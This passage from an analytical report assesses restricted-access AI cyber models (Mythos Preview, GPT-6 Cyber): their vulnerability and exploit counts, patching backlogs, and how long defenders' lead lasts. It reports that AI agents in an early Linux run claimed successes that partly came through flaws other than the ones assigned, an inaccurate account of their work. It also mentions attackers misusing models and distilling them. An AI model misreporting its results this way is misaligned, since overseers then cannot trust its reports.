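The first reason has become less convincing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes how Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analyzed Anthropic's figures for 2 November. The number of candidates had risen to 37,966, of which 7,349 appeared in Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity set aside 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, leaving 5,276 that he counts as real and distinct. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and had received reports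 of another 4,866. Anthropic had yet to report the other 193.

The 217 fixes amount to about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and many of those reports were recent, as Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger since September. The fixes amount to about 0.6% of all candidates, but most candidates had never reached a maintainer.

The older reports are a better test. Even if all 217 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have publicly fixed fewer than one in seven of those flaws after more than five months. The real share may be higher, because maintainers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it and Anthropic may have withdrawn or merged some early reports. But these reports passed the 90-day mark in August, and Garrity found only 15 new fixes between September and November.

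### What GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox and Linux

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox and on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. In Firefox, they found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. They also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the findings by the time OpenAI announced the model, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). A few days later, ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* described all 81 flaws as patched.

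The Linux search was much larger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran it in mid-October. One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user's programs can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines of code. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each bug on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours.

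Other agents then wrote exploits for the most promising bugs, with Linux's standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine. Many relied on the same flaws, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. An attacker would first need a way to run a program on the computer, so these flaws are less dangerous on their own than the FreeBSD flaw that let in anyone on the internet.

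Even working exploits needed checking. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. Patching the assigned flaw would have left the other one open. OpenAI added an independent check to confirm that each exploit used the assigned flaw, and its researchers review every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

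By November, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to The Indian Express. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws it had found already had patches in the main version of Linux, and another 43 had patches waiting in a preparatory version. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, overstates this, because most of the patches were only proposals. It is unclear how many of the 61 fixes resulted from OpenAI's work, since other people were finding the same flaws.

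| Search | Candidates | Confirmed | Working exploits | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, 2 November | 37,966 | 5,276 | No total given | 5,083 | 217 |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Linux | 2,308 | 1,724 | 948 distinct flaws | 304 critical findings | 61 after ten days |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | No total given | 81 new, high severity | No total given | 81 | More than 60 at launch |

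The rows differ in more than the model used. Mozilla employs engineers to fix one product, while Anthropic's reports went to many projects, often run by volunteers. The Linux count was also taken within days of the search, so its low number of fixes is still weak evidence of how fast maintainers will respond.

### What the restricted models added

Early access is worth its drawbacks only if the restricted model can do something that a public model cannot. Mozilla's work on Firefox offers some evidence that it can. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found for Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 vulnerabilities in code that Mozilla had already searched with several generations of leading models. These comparisons were not controlled, and people find more flaws with any model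 as they gain experience with such searches and spend more on them.

Some experts doubt that Mythos has a large advantage over other models. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) quotes him as calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities. Any customer could use Opus 4.6, and in Anthropic's March tests on Firefox, finding a flaw with that model cost about a tenth as much as writing an exploit. A maintainer who needed only a list of flaws could therefore have started looking for them before Glasswing existed.

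The restricted models had a clearer advantage in writing exploits. Clubic reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced working Linux exploits for 948 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, produced them for 166 with the same search tool. The 166 figure is uncertain, because Help Net Security gives it as the size of a sample of exploits that OpenAI studied for new techniques. In a comparison reported by TechRadar, GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted model from the spring, developed 24 working Linux exploits. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra did not refuse.

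OpenAI's researchers had too many candidate flaws to review by hand, so they used the exploits to decide which ones maintainers should see first. The Linux run cost $1,213,430 in total, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw, and an attacker needs only one that works. In the sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI found ten techniques that were new to its own team and to outside experts, and it kept the details private. Writing exploits is therefore both the ability that most distinguishes the restricted models and the one most worth keeping from attackers.

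Anthropic says that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Claude Security launched. Over a longer period, maintainers had fixed 97 of the open-source flaws found by the stronger Mythos Preview. The 2,100 may include many minor flaws, so the comparison can't show which model is better. But it suggests that the number of repairs depended less on the model's strength than on who was responsible for making them. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, noting that its business customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who learn of the flaw from a stranger.

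### Why patching falls behind

Every step after discovery takes some human attention. Before reporting a flaw in open-source software, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. Validation was already delaying reports before Glasswing's results came in. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic as saying he had several hundred possible Linux bugs that he couldn't report because he hadn't validated them and didn't want to send maintainers "potential slop". In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

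Skipping the review moves the work to the maintainers. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, and it had launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34 and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. These reports were far less accurate than the 90.6% that the outside firms measured on serious flaws in May, though curl is one of the most closely examined open-source projects, so its share of false reports may be unusually high.

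Genuine reports can also arrive too quickly. In May, Anthropic said that several maintainers were badly short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed time to design patches. Besides writing a patch, a maintainer has to make sure that it closes every route to the flaw and doesn't break programs that depend on the old behaviour.

Linux's developers have struggled too, although there are far more of them than on most open-source projects. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 by August and was approaching 2,000. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote that "we are completely overwhelmed" and estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches his team handled in one cycle were low-priority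 changes driven by AI.

By the same numbers, Linux developers were fixing at least three times as many flaws per release as before. They used AI models to review patches and weed out reports of bugs that didn't exist. They also deleted old drivers that hardly anyone used, which removed the need to fix them. By November, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, saw signs of improvement. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, fixes were arriving faster than new reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point.

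Well-funded software companies have also increased their patching. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in Chrome in June. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, and Oracle was fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. The patching bottleneck is therefore worst for projects with few maintainers, including some that large companies depend on.

Paying to find bugs does little for such a project unless the money also pays for repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them, then help to write patches and tests. In its Linux work, OpenAI also gave a model the relevant code, told it to look for variants of the same mistake, and had it draft patches. If engineers check these drafts well, maintainers get a nearly finished repair; otherwise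 they have to examine a patch as well as a bug report.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and opened Fable 5 to the public 63 days later, on 9 June. Anthropic says that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the patch. At that pace, a flaw reported on 7 April would have had a patch by 21 April, and users would have had until about 5 June to install it, four days before Fable 5's release. For flaws reported in May, the 45 days would have ended after the release.

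Even this timetable is optimistic. The two-week average leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, however long they have been open, and as of May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious ones. The 45 days are a courtesy period and don't measure how fast people install updates. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier.

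Some patches take much longer to reach the people they protect. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security component used in billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers of wolfSSL patched the flaw, but a company that built wolfSSL into a router or a payment terminal still has to release its own update, and the device's owner then has to install it.

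After Fable's release, defenders kept their lead over attackers who couldn't get past its safeguards. That lead lasts until a comparable model appears without such safeguards. If Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months is right, many other companies will have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027. But Anthropic had an interest in making its programme look urgent, and the other companies might add safeguards of their own.

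An open-weight release would end defenders' lead most completely, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A model four months behind Mythos Preview would have appeared in early August, and one seven months behind in early November. Open-weight models can already find easier flaws, as Kimi K2.7 did when Anthropic tested it on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report about Fable 5, so the gap that matters is in finding difficult flaws and developing complete exploits.

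| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's announcement to Fable 5's public release | 63 days |
| Average time to patch a serious flaw, among those patched by May | About 14 days |
| Usual wait after a patch before researchers publish details | About 45 days |
| Usual limit before researchers publish an unpatched flaw | 90 days |
| Anthropic's forecast for comparable models, counted from April | About 8 to 14 months |

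How long a lead defenders need varies by project. An eight-month lead is long enough for Mozilla, which can fix a flaw within weeks and send the update to users automatically. It has been too short for most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's ledger, unless maintainers have fixed many more than the ledger records.

Defenders can also lose their lead on a particular flaw when someone else finds it. GPT-6 Cyber helped build exploits for 948 Linux flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown and 360 were already known to other people. When OpenAI finished its analysis, people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 of the flaws. Attackers can read those discussions, so an unpatched flaw under public discussion is worse for defenders than one that only OpenAI knows about.

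Firefox shows how repeated access can help defenders. Mozilla searched its code with Opus 4.6, then with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI searched it with GPT-6 Cyber, with repairs after each round. If attackers later get a model as strong as Mythos Preview, Mozilla will already have removed hundreds of the flaws such a model finds. Attackers will have to work harder than they would have in April, though they may still find other flaws, because two searches with the same model can turn up different bugs and programmers keep adding new code.

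### How attackers have used AI

Attackers have misused other AI models without an unrestricted copy of Mythos. *Anthropic Puts Claude 4.5 on Cyber Defense Frontlines* (Ticong, 2025) describes Anthropic's August 2025 report that criminals and spies had misused its Claude models for extortion, fraud and espionage. Those were closed models, which Anthropic could monitor. The exposed prompt histories that Cisco Talos studied in 2026 also came mostly from closed models, although Talos researcher David Bianco says that state-sponsored groups now host their own models.

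By May 2026, Google had confirmed the first case of real attackers using a zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. HotHardware doesn't name the model, but the type of model matters for judging restricted access. If the attackers used a closed public model, better safeguards might have stopped them, but no provider's vetting could have kept them from using an open-weight model.

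OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, so that it learns some of the same skills. A group that succeeded could shorten defenders' lead without stealing an account or waiting for an open-weight release, but it would need many answers on the subjects that the safeguards restrict.

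The broadest figures are discouraging but hard to interpret. ITPro reports that, according to Google's threat intelligence group, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between the start of 2026 and October, and the number that attackers exploited rose similarly. More disclosures are partly good news, because many come from defenders who are looking harder. More exploitation is bad, but Google's figures as ITPro gives them don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. They also don't separate attackers who found a flaw themselves from those who worked backwards from a published patch, as Calif did with FreeBSD in a day.

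Garrity found that attackers were exploiting almost none of the Glasswing flaws in the public vulnerability register. He takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic claimed. It would also fit a successful head start, in which defenders found the flaws first and attackers never caught up. But maintainers have publicly fixed so few of the flaws that a more likely explanation is that attackers haven't found them or haven't needed them. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because intruders who exploit an unknown flaw try to keep it secret.

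Defenders can gain from these models without patching anything, and a count of patched flaws would leave out those gains. At one Glasswing partner bank, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. However, Anthropic chose this example and has not said how often its partners stop attacks this way.

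### What would show a net gain

A good test of whether early access leaves defenders ahead would measure how many flaws were patched before attackers could exploit them. When a strong open-weight model is released, researchers could run it on the versions of widely used programs that were current in April 2026, before Glasswing began. They would then check how many of the flaws it found had been patched by the release date, and on how many machines. Counting the flaws found through early access can't show whether defenders are ahead, because the count would rise even if nobody repaired anything.

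Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open-weight model finds 100 exploitable flaws in the April versions. Glasswing's members had found 70 of them, maintainers had patched 40 of those, and most users had installed 25 of the patches in time. If defenders with public models would have found and repaired 10 of those 25 flaws by the same date, the gain from early access is 15 repaired flaws rather than 25.

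Estimating those 10 is the hardest part, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without Glasswing. Researchers could get closer by randomly splitting similar open-source projects into two groups, then scanning one with the restricted model and the other with the best public model. Both groups would need the same help with patches, or the comparison would also measure the effect of extra engineers. Comparing Glasswing members with other companies would be much less reliable, because Anthropic picked organisations with important software and large security teams.

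The same study would have to subtract the harm that early access caused, including attacks using stolen or misused accounts, attacks based on leaked reports of unpatched flaws, and attacks on people who were slow to install a patch that revealed the flaw. It would also have to count the defenders left with weaker tools during the restricted period and the flaws they could have repaired with the stronger model. Anthropic and OpenAI have records of who had access and what each user found, maintainers know when they repaired each flaw, and companies that investigate intrusions know which flaws attackers used. A credible answer depends on all of them sharing dates for the same flaws.
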